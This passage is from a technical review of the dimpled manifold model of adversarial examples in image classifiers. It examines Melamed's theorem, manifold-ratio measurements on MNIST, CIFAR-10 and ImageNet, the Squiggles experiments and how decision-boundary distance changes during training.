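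$$z = \alpha\Big(\sum_{i\in I_-}\hat w_i-\sum_{i\in I_+}\hat w_i\Big),$$

where $\alpha > 0$ sets its length. For a negative score, $z$ has the opposite sign.

Adding $z$ changes the input of neuron $i$ by $\hat w_i^\top z$. The neuron's own term in $z$ contributes about $\alpha\ell/d$, positive for neurons in $I_-$ and negative for those in $I_+$. All the other terms together contribute a random amount of about $\alpha\sqrt{\ell m}/d$. When $\ell$ is much larger than $m$, each neuron's own term wins. The inputs of the neurons that lower the score then go up, the inputs of those that raise it go down, and with a large enough $\alpha$ the score changes sign. The theorem guarantees that this happens for some perturbation with

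$$\|z\| \;\le\; 8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ counts the active neurons whose output weights have the opposite sign to the score. The probability is at least $1-5(me^{-\ell/16}+d^{-1/2})$, or about 91% in the CIFAR-10 example.

The direction of $z$ is the same for every image, except for its sign. So the same perturbation, if long enough, works for many images of one class, and its negative works for the other class.

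The proof also requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$. With $\ell = 2{,}856$ and $d = 3{,}072$, this allows at most eight hidden neurons, because the right side is about 2,730 for eight and 3,180 for nine. A network with 4,000 hidden neurons, like the one in the synthetic runs, would need about four million perpendicular directions. Theorem 4.1 does not have this requirement, which Melamed and colleagues call a technical limitation of their proof. They note that other theoretical work makes a similar assumption.

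The bound on the perturbation's length is also too loose to be informative at this size. If a quarter of the neurons count towards $k'$, the bound is about 47 times the score. An image with entries of size 1 has a length of about 55, so the bound exceeds the image's length for any score above 1.2. The theorem describes how perturbations scale in very high dimensions. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) supports using the ordinary gradient in a similar setting by proving that two-layer networks are almost linear in certain directions between a data point and its adversarial example.

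### Smaller starting weights and regularisation

If the perpendicular gradient is left over from the start, smaller starting weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues proved that if each weight starts with standard deviation $\beta$, the perpendicular gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$, with the same high probability as before. Reducing $\beta$ from the usual $1/\sqrt{d}$ to $1/(d\sqrt{2})$ brings the gradient down to at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. If the network's score is about 1, an attacker who moves perpendicular to the data would then need a perturbation about as long as the image.

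L2 regularisation has a similar effect. It adds $\tfrac12\lambda\sum_i\|w_i\|^2$ to the loss, so each step multiplies the perpendicular weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, and the gradient of the data loss is zero in those directions. After $T$ steps the upper bound has been multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. With the learning rate and weight decay of the synthetic runs, $1-\eta\lambda$ is 0.9998, and the bound would take about 22,000 steps to reach the same limit of 0.018.

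Melamed and colleagues tested both measures on 7 points on a line in a plane and 25 points on a plane in three-dimensional space. The boundary moved much further from the data in the perpendicular direction. In one version of the three-dimensional experiment, the boundary went from dimpled to almost perpendicular to the data plane, although the data and their labels were the same.

They also trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by larger factors increased the distance that unrestricted and off-manifold attacks had to cover, but hardly changed it for on-manifold attacks. This is good evidence that the starting weights cause part of the vulnerability.

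*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reports that larger starting weights also made graph neural networks, which classify nodes in a network, such as papers linked to one another, easier to attack. For some attack sizes, the difference in accuracy was 5 to 15%.

### Left over from the start or built by training

The theorem and the dimpled manifold model both predict a large gradient perpendicular to the data, but for different reasons. Shamir and colleagues argue that networks develop this gradient because it makes the training examples easier to fit. In the theorem, the gradient doesn't help training and remains only because gradient descent cannot remove it.

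Clinging and dimpling can occur even if training never changes the slope across the sheet. With a fixed slope $s$, the boundary lies at height $-f/s$ above a point on the sheet with score $f$. When red and blue points alternate, a network can quickly reduce its loss by moving its most confident wrong scores towards zero, and this alone pulls the boundary towards the sheet. The boundary then bends as the network learns to give red points positive scores and blue points negative ones. Observing both phases in an experiment therefore does not show that training made the slope steep.

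The synthetic runs cannot settle the matter either, because their wide network probably had a steep slope before training. With PyTorch's default starting weights and output weights of exactly 1 or −1, a network with 4,000 hidden neurons and three inputs begins with a typical slope of about 15 along each axis.

Training could also change the slope across the sheet, because Shamir and colleagues placed the sheet at height 0.5 instead of through the origin. Each update to a neuron's weights therefore had a vertical part. The smallest subspace through the origin that contains this sheet is the whole three-dimensional space, so $\ell = 0$ and Theorem 4.1 does not apply. The same is true of a line at height 0.5 in the square.

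Moving a flat data set away from the origin makes much less difference in a space with thousands of directions perpendicular to the data than in a cube, where there is only one. Every update still consists of a part along the data and a part in the direction of the shift, so training can change the weights in only one perpendicular direction. The weights in all the others keep their starting values.

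The theorem explains the randomness that the dimpled manifold model had to assume. A perpendicular perturbation made of random starting weights will look like static. In the CIFAR-10 example, it would differ systematically from ordinary noise only in lacking the 216 patterns along which images vary most.

Perturbations for different images in the same network would still be related, because the images share active neurons. If half the neurons are active at each of two images and a quarter are active at both, the angle between the parts of their gradients perpendicular to the data is about 60 degrees.

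Two networks with different starting weights, however, would have gradients whose perpendicular parts are within a few degrees of a right angle to each other. This does not fit how well the universal perturbations in the previous section transferred. Leftover starting weights may add noise to real perturbations, but they cannot produce the part that transfers.

Even untrained networks have adversarial perturbations. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that in a random network of fixed depth, a small step along the gradient, with length of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ relative to the input, usually reverses the sign of the output. This happens because the network behaves almost like a random linear function near any given input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves a similar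 result for random convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Both results extend the previous section's estimate for a flat, randomly oriented boundary to networks.

### Does longer training remove the effect?

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) objected in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that the effect in Melamed's theorem disappears if training continues until it converges. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the trained parts of the weights keep growing while the leftover parts stay the same, and the leftover parts' share of each weight shrinks toward zero. Haldar and colleagues attributed the vulnerability in Melamed's setting to limited training and large starting weights.

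The objection is correct about the limit, but training approaches that limit very slowly. As the score $s$ of an example grows, the gradient of its loss shrinks like $e^{-s}$, so the score grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a score of 10 to 20 takes roughly $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as many steps as it took to reach 10.

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved a similar slowdown for a network with two hidden neurons and two training examples, at −1 and 1 on a line. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, the most robust position, but for almost all starting weights, its distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. The example has no off-manifold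 direction, so it supports the reply to Haldar and colleagues only by analogy.

Real data also vary a little in the directions that the theorem treats as perfectly flat, and this variation gives the weights a weak training signal. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) analyzes this case for linear models, where the number of steps needed to learn the low-variance directions grows with $(\sigma_\parallel/\sigma_\perp)^2$. Here $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ are the standard deviations of the data along and across the manifold. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance and the other 2,856 account for 5%. The average ratio of variances is about 250, so learning across the manifold should take hundreds of times longer than learning along it.

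If slow learning is the cause, very long ordinary training should make networks more robust, and the same paper reports that it does. After 4,000 epochs without adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 network kept about 60% accuracy under PGD with an L∞ limit of 8/255. On MNIST, 1,000 epochs with an optimiser that takes larger steps in flat directions gave about 80% accuracy at a limit of 0.3.

These numbers need to be confirmed with stronger attacks. A network trained for so long can have a loss so close to zero that computer arithmetic rounds its gradient to zero, and PGD then fails even if an adversarial example is nearby. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the 47% that the paper cites for adversarial training, which is a reason for suspicion. Long training also brought no improvement in networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers and is used in many modern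 image classifiers.

### The gap between data dimension and input dimension

The vulnerability can remain after training converges if the off-manifold directions help to tell the classes apart. Haldar and colleagues prove this for data that form several flat clusters, each with its own random shift away from the others. Part of each shift is perpendicular to the directions in which the clusters extend. A fully trained two-layer network uses these shifts, and an attacker can fool it by moving an input along a sum of them, each added or subtracted depending on its cluster's label. This perturbation depends on the data and not on the starting weights.

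As the number of perpendicular directions grows, the theorem's bound on the L∞ size of an off-manifold perturbation falls to zero, while its bound on the L2 size falls at first and then levels off. The L2 bound for on-manifold perturbations is similar or slightly smaller, so the theorem does not predict the large difference in L2 distance that a dimpled boundary implies.

Simulations with 100-dimensional data matched the theorem. Smaller starting weights or weight decay helped only slightly. As input dimensions were added, a smaller share of unrestricted perturbations lay along the manifold, but the same would happen with random directions.

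Varying image resolution is a more realistic test, because enlarging a picture adds pixels without adding much content. Haldar and colleagues trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side, and found that the networks became easier to attack as resolution increased. The number of inputs rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the data's dimension rose only from 29 to 31.

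In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found the same trend across several image collections and many architectures. The smallest distortion that achieved a fixed success rate fell steadily as resolution increased. They do not settle whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. Networks with different input sizes also differ in their filters, starting weights and training behaviour, so varying the resolution cannot separate the two explanations.

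Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to distance without any training at all. They model the region that a network assigns to a class as an ellipsoid with $q$ dimensions, placed at random in a cube with $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-q}{6} + \max\Big(0,\; \sqrt{q/6}-R\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. That is still a distance of 7, compared with the 0.5 that Shamir and colleagues allowed their attack. The formula captures the trend, but a random ellipsoid is much further from a typical point than a real class region is from a photograph.

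A larger gap between the two dimensions does not determine what a perturbation looks like. Haldar and colleagues also added a grey border to MNIST digits. A three-pixel border raised the number of pixels from 784 to 1,156. The digits and the distances between them stayed the same, but the network became less robust. Any change to the border moves an image off the manifold, because the border is identical in every training image.

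In a fully connected network trained on these pictures, every neuron has a separate weight for every pixel. All the border pixels have the value 0.5, so each training step changes all of a neuron's border weights by the same amount. The gradient on the border is therefore the sum of static from the starting weights and a uniform lightening or darkening of the whole frame from training. Both patterns are perpendicular to the data, but only the static looks like noise.

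## How far real perturbations leave the image manifold

A grey border is off-manifold by construction, but the shape of the manifold of photographs is unknown, so researchers have to estimate it before they can test whether a perturbation leaves it. Shamir and colleagues did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that adversarial perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the estimated manifold. But on two of the three data sets, a random direction would be even closer to perpendicular.

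### Splitting a perturbation into two parts

In an autoencoder, the encoder turns an image $x$ into a code of $k$ numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an image $x'$ from the code. The images the decoder can produce form a surface with at most $k$ dimensions, which stands in for the unknown image manifold.

To find the directions that run along the surface, Shamir and colleagues change one number in the code slightly and decode the result. The difference between the new image and $x'$ is a short step along the surface. Doing this for each of the $k$ numbers gives $k$ steps, which together span the tangent space, the flat space that touches the surface at $x'$. A perturbation $d$ then splits into $d_{\text{on}}$, the vector in the tangent space closest to $d$, and a remainder perpendicular to that space. The result for each image is the ratio

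$$R = \frac{\|d\|}{\|d_{\text{on}}\|}.$$

$R$ is 1 for a perturbation that lies entirely along the manifold and grows without limit as the perturbation becomes perpendicular to it. The fraction of the perturbation's squared length that lies along the manifold is $1/R^2$.

The classifiers were a small fully connected network for MNIST, a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and the standard 50-layer network ResNet50 for ImageNet. The perturbations came from an L2 PGD attack that stopped as soon as the classifier's prediction changed. On ImageNet each step was 0.8 long, but in a second experiment an attack with smaller steps needed a perturbation only 0.149 long on average. One step was therefore probably enough for most images, so the ImageNet ratio describes little more than the direction of a single input gradient.

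### Ratios close to those of random directions

The table compares the average ratios with the value $\sqrt{n/k}$ for random directions, and converts both into on-manifold shares.

| Data set | $R$, adversarial | $R$, random | Share, adversarial | Share, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7.0 | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.9 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.5 | 3.3% | 2.4% |

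If the decision boundary lay flat against the manifold, the adversarial shares would be close to zero. The share is instead more than three times that of random directions on MNIST and about 1.4 times on ImageNet. Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations are more perpendicular to the manifold than random directions are, and only slightly. The CIFAR-10 boundary is tilted about 10 degrees from the manifold, compared with about 12 degrees for a randomly oriented boundary.

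Even the CIFAR-10 difference is somewhat uncertain. Shamir and colleagues averaged $R$ over the images, and the shares in the table are the inverse squares of those averages. Averaging each image's share instead would give values at least as large. If $R$ varied between images by about a third of its average, the CIFAR-10 share would reach the chance level. Shamir and colleagues give standard deviations for their artificial data, but not for these three data sets.

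The chance values need a smaller correction, because $\sqrt{n/k}$ is a lower limit on the average ratio for random directions, not an upper limit as Shamir and colleagues describe it. The exact average is about 7.3 for MNIST and barely differs from $\sqrt{n/k}$ for the other two datasets, so the correction doesn't change the comparison.

They acknowledge that the MNIST ratio is lower than expected, and suggest that this is because a linear classifier can already separate the digits well. In that case the boundary doesn't need to bend much around individual examples. This is plausible for MNIST but does not extend to ImageNet, where linear classifiers on raw pixels do poorly and the ratio is still below chance. They also point out that a ratio above $\sqrt{2}$ means an angle of more than 45 degrees to the manifold, but random directions easily exceed that angle on all three data sets.

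Shamir and colleagues also measured how much of a perturbation's effect comes from its on-manifold part. They used logits, the scores a network gives each class before converting them to probabilities. The whole perturbation raises the new class's logit relative to the original class's. The on-manifold part alone produced 8% of this change on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. They conclude that the off-manifold part mainly caused the change in the networks' answers.

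These percentages add little information to the ratios. If the logits are roughly linear near an image and the perturbation follows their gradient, the on-manifold part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length, so the ratios predict shares of 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3%. The off-manifold part dominates because 96 to 98% of independent directions are off-manifold. With a randomly oriented boundary, the on-manifold share would be 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet, almost exactly what Shamir and colleagues measured.

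Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, made a similar measurement to find out when an input gradient, often used to highlight the pixels behind a network's answer, is meaningful to people. They projected gradients onto tangent spaces for six image collections, including handwritten letters, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. In all six, the on-manifold part of the gradient was on average longer than expected by chance.

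This agrees with the MNIST and ImageNet ratios but not the CIFAR-10 one. However, the two CIFAR-10 experiments differ importantly in their training images. Bordt and colleagues passed the photographs through an autoencoder with a 144-number code and trained the classifier on the rebuilt images, so every training image lay exactly on the estimated manifold. Shamir and colleagues used a classifier trained on the original photographs. Bordt and colleagues also used the gradient of a single class score, while an attack follows the gradient of the difference between two class scores.

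One observed trend fits the dimpled manifold model. During ordinary training, the gradient turned away from the manifold as the network fitted the labels more closely, as it would if a steep slope were growing across the manifold. But the trained networks' gradients were still closer to the manifold than random directions are, so they had not turned as far as they would if the decision boundary lay flat against the manifold.

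### Attacks restricted to one part

In a second experiment, Shamir and colleagues projected the gradient before each PGD step onto either the tangent space or the directions perpendicular to it, then rescaled the step to its usual length. They compared how far each attack had to move an image to change the classifier's prediction.

On-manifold attacks had to move the image 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as unrestricted ones, while off-manifold attacks needed almost no extra distance. Shamir and colleagues present this as further support for their model. They do not mention that nearly the same numbers can be calculated from $R$ alone.

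Suppose that the score difference $f$ is linear near the image, with gradient $g$, so that the boundary is $f/\|g\|$ away. An attacker who must stay on the manifold can use only the on-manifold part of the gradient and needs a length of $f/\|g_{\text{on}}\|$. Off the manifold the length is $f/\|g_{\text{off}}\|$. Since the unrestricted perturbation points along $g$, the ratio $\|g\|/\|g_{\text{on}}\|$ is simply $R$, and the two restricted lengths relative to the unrestricted one are

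$$\frac{\|g\|}{\|g_{\text{on}}\|} = R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\|g\|}{\|g_{\text{off}}\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-1/R^2}}.$$

A copy of *The Dimpled Manifold Model* on Melamed's website gives the average length of the unrestricted perturbations and the relative lengths of the others. The table compares these lengths with the linear prediction.

| Data set | Unrestricted length | On-manifold, measured | On-manifold, predicted | Off-manifold, measured | Off-manifold, predicted |
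|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 364% | 368% | 103% | 104% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 623% | 559% | 101% | 102% |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 570% | 550% | 102% | 102% |

The second experiment therefore nearly repeats the first. Measurement and prediction differ most on CIFAR-10, where the on-manifold attack moved the image by 1.87 and the linear prediction is about 1.68. The step size could easily account for this gap. The attack took steps of length 1.2 and stopped at the first success, so it often overshot the boundary.

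Again, only the on-manifold distance for CIFAR-10 is larger than it would be with a randomly oriented boundary. On MNIST, the distance to the boundary along the manifold is much shorter than it would be with a random boundary.

The close match with the linear prediction also fits poorly with the dimple picture. In the earlier smooth-wave example, the gradient at each training example is exactly perpendicular to the sheet, so $R$ is infinite and the linear formula predicts that no on-manifold attack can succeed. But one succeeds at 25 times the unrestricted distance, because the dimple ends there. The formula should therefore badly overestimate the on-manifold distance around an image at the deepest point of a dimple.

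Shamir and colleagues' measurements on test images show no such overestimate. Near these images, the boundary behaves more like a slightly tilted flat surface. But test images need not lie at the deepest point of a dimple, and the linear formula is much more accurate on the side of a dimple.

In June 2021, the month the paper appeared, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos explaining machine-learning research, disagreed with it in a 74-minute video and proposed an alternative he called the "stretchy feature model". He published the video on 27 June, a day after posting replication code, *dimple_test.ipynb* (2021). He does not explain the alternative in his written summary of the video. Shamir and colleagues do not mention the video in their paper.

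### How good is the estimated manifold?

These ratios all depend on the autoencoder. If its tangent space points in the wrong directions, the split into on-manifold and off-manifold parts is meaningless. The tangent space is also taken at the reconstructed image $x'$, while the perturbation starts from the original $x$. Shamir and colleagues assume the two images are close enough for this not to matter.

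Their own measurements make that doubtful. The average distance between an image and its rebuilt version was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, or about 2, 26 and 260 times the length of the average unrestricted perturbation. On ImageNet, this distance is almost a third of the typical distance between two different pictures. The tangent directions at $x$ and $x'$ could still agree if the manifold is nearly flat between them, but Shamir and colleagues did not test this.

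The reported reconstruction distances also contradict the reported mean squared errors. The squared distance between two images is $n$ times the mean squared error per number, so the distances above imply mean squared errors of about 0.0056, 0.020 and 0.010. Shamir and colleagues report 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0001, which are smaller by factors of roughly 190, 200 and 100.

One possible explanation is that the errors were divided an extra time by the number of images in a batch. The ImageNet test set contained exactly 100 images, and batches of 200 would fit the other two factors within rounding. In that case, the large distances are correct. If the small errors are correct instead, the distances shrink to about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, which are still larger than the average perturbation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

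A distance of 7.88 on CIFAR-10 means a typical error of about 36 out of 255 in each color value of the image. An autoencoder with errors this large must lose much of the fine detail in a photograph. Changes to that detail count as off-manifold, even when they would turn one natural photograph into another. The estimate could therefore make perturbations look more perpendicular to the image manifold than they are.

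The autoencoders' training data are another limitation. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was trained only on pictures of planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. Shamir and colleagues attacked only images from these classes, but many attacks on planes ended in a class that the autoencoder was not trained on, such as "bird" or "ship". Its tangent space may lack directions that lead towards natural birds and ships, and any part of a perturbation along those directions would count as off-manifold. This could explain why CIFAR-10 is the only data set with a ratio above chance.

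Shamir and colleagues note that their autoencoders may use too many dimensions, and that the real values of $R$ would then be larger. This is true, because removing directions from the tangent space can only shorten $d_{\text{on}}$, but it also raises the ratio for random directions. Using a nearest-neighbour method that tends to give values that are too low, Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images of one class and about 45 for larger photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. The ratio for random directions would be about 12 for CIFAR-10 with 20 dimensions and about 58 for ImageNet with 45. To support the dimpled manifold model, the measured ratios would have to rise at least as much as the ratios for random directions.

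In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) build image manifolds with controlled geometry to study how well a model can fit them. The same approach could avoid the uncertain estimates here, since artificial images can lie on a manifold whose tangent directions are known exactly.

### Artificial images on flat and curved manifolds

In an experiment of this kind in the first version of the dimpled manifold paper, Shamir and colleagues drew random codes of 128 numbers between 0 and 1, and labelled each code by whether its average was above or below 0.5. They expanded the codes to 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, in three ways. One used only weighted sums, which makes the manifold flat. The other two bent this flat surface by passing each number through either a sine wave or a Chebyshev polynomial, a function that oscillates between fixed limits.

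For each version, Shamir and colleagues trained a fully connected network to separate the two classes. They then took a single gradient step from each of 100 new points and calculated $R$ from the exact tangent space. The random value is 4.9 in all three cases.

| Mapping from codes to images | Accuracy | $R$ | On-manifold share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97% | 1.0001 | 99.98% |
| Sine waves | 94% | 32.77 | 0.09% |
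| Polynomials | 93% | 18.11 | 0.30% |

For manifolds curved with sine waves, the on-manifold share of the perturbations is about 45 times smaller than for random directions. For those curved with polynomials, it is about 14 times smaller. The perturbations were also too short to reach images of the other class. In the sine version, perturbations that took the network from at least 90% confidence in one class to at least 90% in the other had a length of about 0.5, while the two closest examples in the data set were more than 25 apart.

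On the flat manifold, the gradient lies almost entirely along the data, and its perpendicular part is only about 1.4% of its length. A decision boundary perpendicular to the manifold would produce such a gradient, and the labels allow one here because a single straight cut separates the classes. Melamed's theorem does not rule out such a small perpendicular part, because Shamir and colleagues trained this network with Adam, whose steps are not combinations of the training images. Even where the theorem applies, the perpendicular slope can be small compared with a steep slope along the data.

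The result is consistent with one version of the argument from training, in which curvature produces dimples, but it does not separate the effect of curvature from the effect of mixing the classes. The oscillations that bend the manifold also mix the two classes in pixel space, so a single straight cut still separates the codes but may no longer separate the images. Either the curvature or this mixing could turn the gradient away from the manifold.

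Part of the high ratio also comes from how the images were made. A sine wave with ten cycles makes short paths on the manifold about 22 times longer. The score changes by the same amount over the longer path, so its slope along the manifold is about 22 times smaller, and $R$ rises even if the slope across the manifold stays the same. Photographs may vary much more smoothly, which would help explain why their ratios stay near chance.

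The ratio also depends on the network. Shamir and colleagues used fully connected networks because neighbouring numbers in their artificial images are unrelated. They report that convolutional networks gave different ratios depending on the order of the numbers, and that some orders gave ratios above 100 with sine waves.

### The Squiggles datasets

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used artificial images that people can also classify. Their Squiggles datasets contain drawings of curves, and the task is to decide whether a curve crosses itself. In the version they studied most closely, a code of 1,200 numbers describes each curve as a sum of sine waves. A program computes 100 points along the curve and draws them as a 60-by-60-pixel greyscale image.

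Every step from the code to the picture is differentiable, so an attacker can use gradients to search for changes to the code instead of the pixels. The result is always another drawing from the same family, so the attack stays on the manifold. The program can also check whether the correct label has changed by testing whether the altered curve crosses itself. With large on-manifold attacks on photographs, this is often unclear.

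Kindermans and Staats trained ResNet-34 on 66 million drawings without repeating any. It classified 98.75% of new drawings correctly. They ran PGD on the codes with nine size limits, the largest 256 times the smallest. The most effective of these attacks lowered accuracy only to 94.8%. An ordinary attack on the pixels, with an L2 limit of 0.15, lowered it to 12.86%, although the changes were very hard to see.

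The limits for codes and pixels are in different units, so comparing the two accuracies requires a common scale. Each picture depends only on the positions of 100 points, or 200 numbers, so the manifold has at most 200 of the 3,600 dimensions. With 200 dimensions, an on-manifold attack against a randomly oriented flat boundary would have to be about 4.2 times as long as an unrestricted one, so it would match the pixel attack at a length of about 0.64. With only 20 dimensions, that length would be about 2.

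Shifting much of a curve by one pixel changes the picture by more than either length. The larger attacks on the codes changed the curves enough to alter many of their true labels, so they must have changed the pictures by more than this. Accuracy still never fell below 94.8%. PGD may have missed some on-manifold errors, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 82 percentage points. Unlike the ratios for photographs, this result shows a strong difference between on-manifold and off-manifold directions that chance cannot explain.

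The few on-manifold errors were mostly hard cases. Kindermans and Staats measured difficulty by how little they had to change a drawing's code to change its true label. By this measure, 53% of the network's ordinary mistakes were extremely close to the true border between the classes, compared with 6% of all drawings. On-manifold adversarial examples were also closer to the border than typical drawings, but adversarial examples from pixel attacks were not, and people can often see at once that the curve in these crosses itself. These results support Stutz's view that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors.

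If pixel attacks succeed because they leave the manifold, training on images around the manifold should help. Kindermans and Staats added random noise to the training pictures, with a typical length of 4.8, 32 times the length of the attack. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This fits an off-manifold explanation, but training with noise also discourages steep slopes in every direction, so the improvement alone does not show whether the errors were off the manifold.

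They also doubled the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels, which leaves the curves and their codes unchanged. The network's ordinary accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best on-manifold attack lowered it only to 98.62%, but pixel attacks became more effective. Almost all the directions added by the higher resolution were off-manifold, so this is a cleaner version of the test Haldar ran on photographs of dogs and churches, though it leaves the same doubt about the cause.

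The conditions were unusually favourable to the network. It reached 89.35% accuracy with only 32,758 different drawings, and 97.95% even with about 2 million. Photograph collections are smaller than the full Squiggles training set and have less reliable labels, so networks trained on photographs probably make more on-manifold errors. Kindermans and Staats note that noise training gave much weaker protection in earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

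The noise-trained network also provides a direct test of whether off-manifold perturbations must look random. Attacks on it concentrated on the part of the drawing that mattered for the answer. When Kindermans and Staats split these perturbations using the exact tangent directions, most of the effect still came from the off-manifold part. A large off-manifold share is unsurprising when at least 94% of all directions are off-manifold, but the perturbations still had visible, meaningful structure.

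## Measurements of the decision boundary in trained networks

The angle of a perturbation shows how the boundary is oriented near a single image. The dimpled manifold model also predicts how the boundary moves during training and how it bends around each example, and several groups have measured both.

### Distance to the boundary during training

Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and plotted the average distance from the test images to the decision boundary during training. The distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs, then fluctuated for many more without falling further. They interpret the fall as the boundary clinging to the image manifold, and the fluctuation as dimples growing in various directions.

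The distance was already small at the start, which they attribute to the high dimension of the input. The earlier estimate for ImageNet supports this explanation. In CIFAR-10, pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a flat, randomly oriented boundary through the average image would lie about 0.25 from a typical image. The unrestricted attack on their other, fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier needed perturbations with an average length of 0.3. As with ImageNet, only the fall in distance counts as evidence for clinging.

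The fall in distance to the boundary does not show which way the boundary turned. The distance is roughly the score divided by its slope, so it shrinks whenever the slope grows faster than the score, whatever the slope's direction. It would also shrink if the network divided the image manifold into smaller regions with boundaries perpendicular to it. Distinguishing these cases would require plotting the on-manifold and off-manifold distances separately for each epoch.

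Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, had made a similar measurement and found a different curve. They used DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that linear version, and repeats until the network's answer changes. For a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the images were very close to the boundary before the first update. The average distance jumped during the first epoch and then declined for the rest of the 40 epochs, even after the error rates had almost stopped changing. A fully connected network on MNIST showed a smaller decline. The abstract also mentions CIFAR-10, but the paper leaves those results to a future version.

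In the initial jump, the boundary moves away from the images instead of clinging to them. This is probably because an untrained network gives all classes nearly the same score, so every image is close to a tie until the first updates pull the scores apart. Shamir and colleagues report no jump, but their curve would not show one if they took the first measurement after an epoch of training.

The long decline doesn't fit the dimpling phase well either, because growing dimples should move the boundary away from the examples. It fits the model's other claim better, because the dimples would become shallower during training if the slope across the manifold kept growing faster than the scores.

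When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples, the distance to the decision boundary still rose sharply in the first epoch but then declined much less than in ordinary training. On MNIST it even rose slightly and ended up nearly twice as large as after ordinary training. Lack of capacity cannot explain the decline in ordinary training, because the same architectures could keep the boundary further away.

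They also found that misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and that the boundary kept moving towards them and eventually crossed many. This agrees with the hammer-blow account of training, but a boundary shaped like an upright wall would also move towards images on its wrong side.

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* estimates the volume of the decision boundary near the data from the share of random points that a short attack can push into another class. Among convolutional networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, those with less boundary volume were more accurate. The dimpled manifold model makes no clear prediction about dropout, though one might expect the opposite result if keeping the boundary close to the images helped a network fit them.

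### The comparison with two phases of learning

Shamir and colleagues cite *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, a 2017 paper by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, as further support. The paper tracked mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, between a network's neurons and its inputs or labels. In Shamir's summary, the neurons first gain information about the inputs and later about the labels. The first phase would correspond to clinging, when the boundary takes on the shape of the manifold, and the second to dimpling.

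Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby originally described a short phase in which the network fits the labels, followed by a long one in which its layers lose information about the inputs. Most of the fitting therefore happens in their first phase, whereas in the dimpled manifold model it happens in the second.

Saxe and colleagues (2018) later also questioned how general the phases are. In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, they found that the loss of information appeared with the tanh activation function, which levels off at both ends, but not with ReLU, which the standard ResNet-50 uses.

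Even a perfect match would not reveal the boundary's shape. Mutual information depends only on how the neurons respond to the data, and a network with a dimpled boundary can respond to every natural image in the same way as one whose boundary forms upright walls.

### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues studied how the decision boundary surrounds an image. They first searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, then for one at right angles to both, and so on, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. They ran the search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and stopped after 50 directions per image to limit computation. The search is approximate, so the true distances to the boundary may be shorter than those measured.

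They compared an ordinary network with one trained on adversarial perturbations of size 0.5. The table converts their accuracy figures into the number of images, out of 100, that lie within a given distance of the boundary along the first or tenth direction.

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
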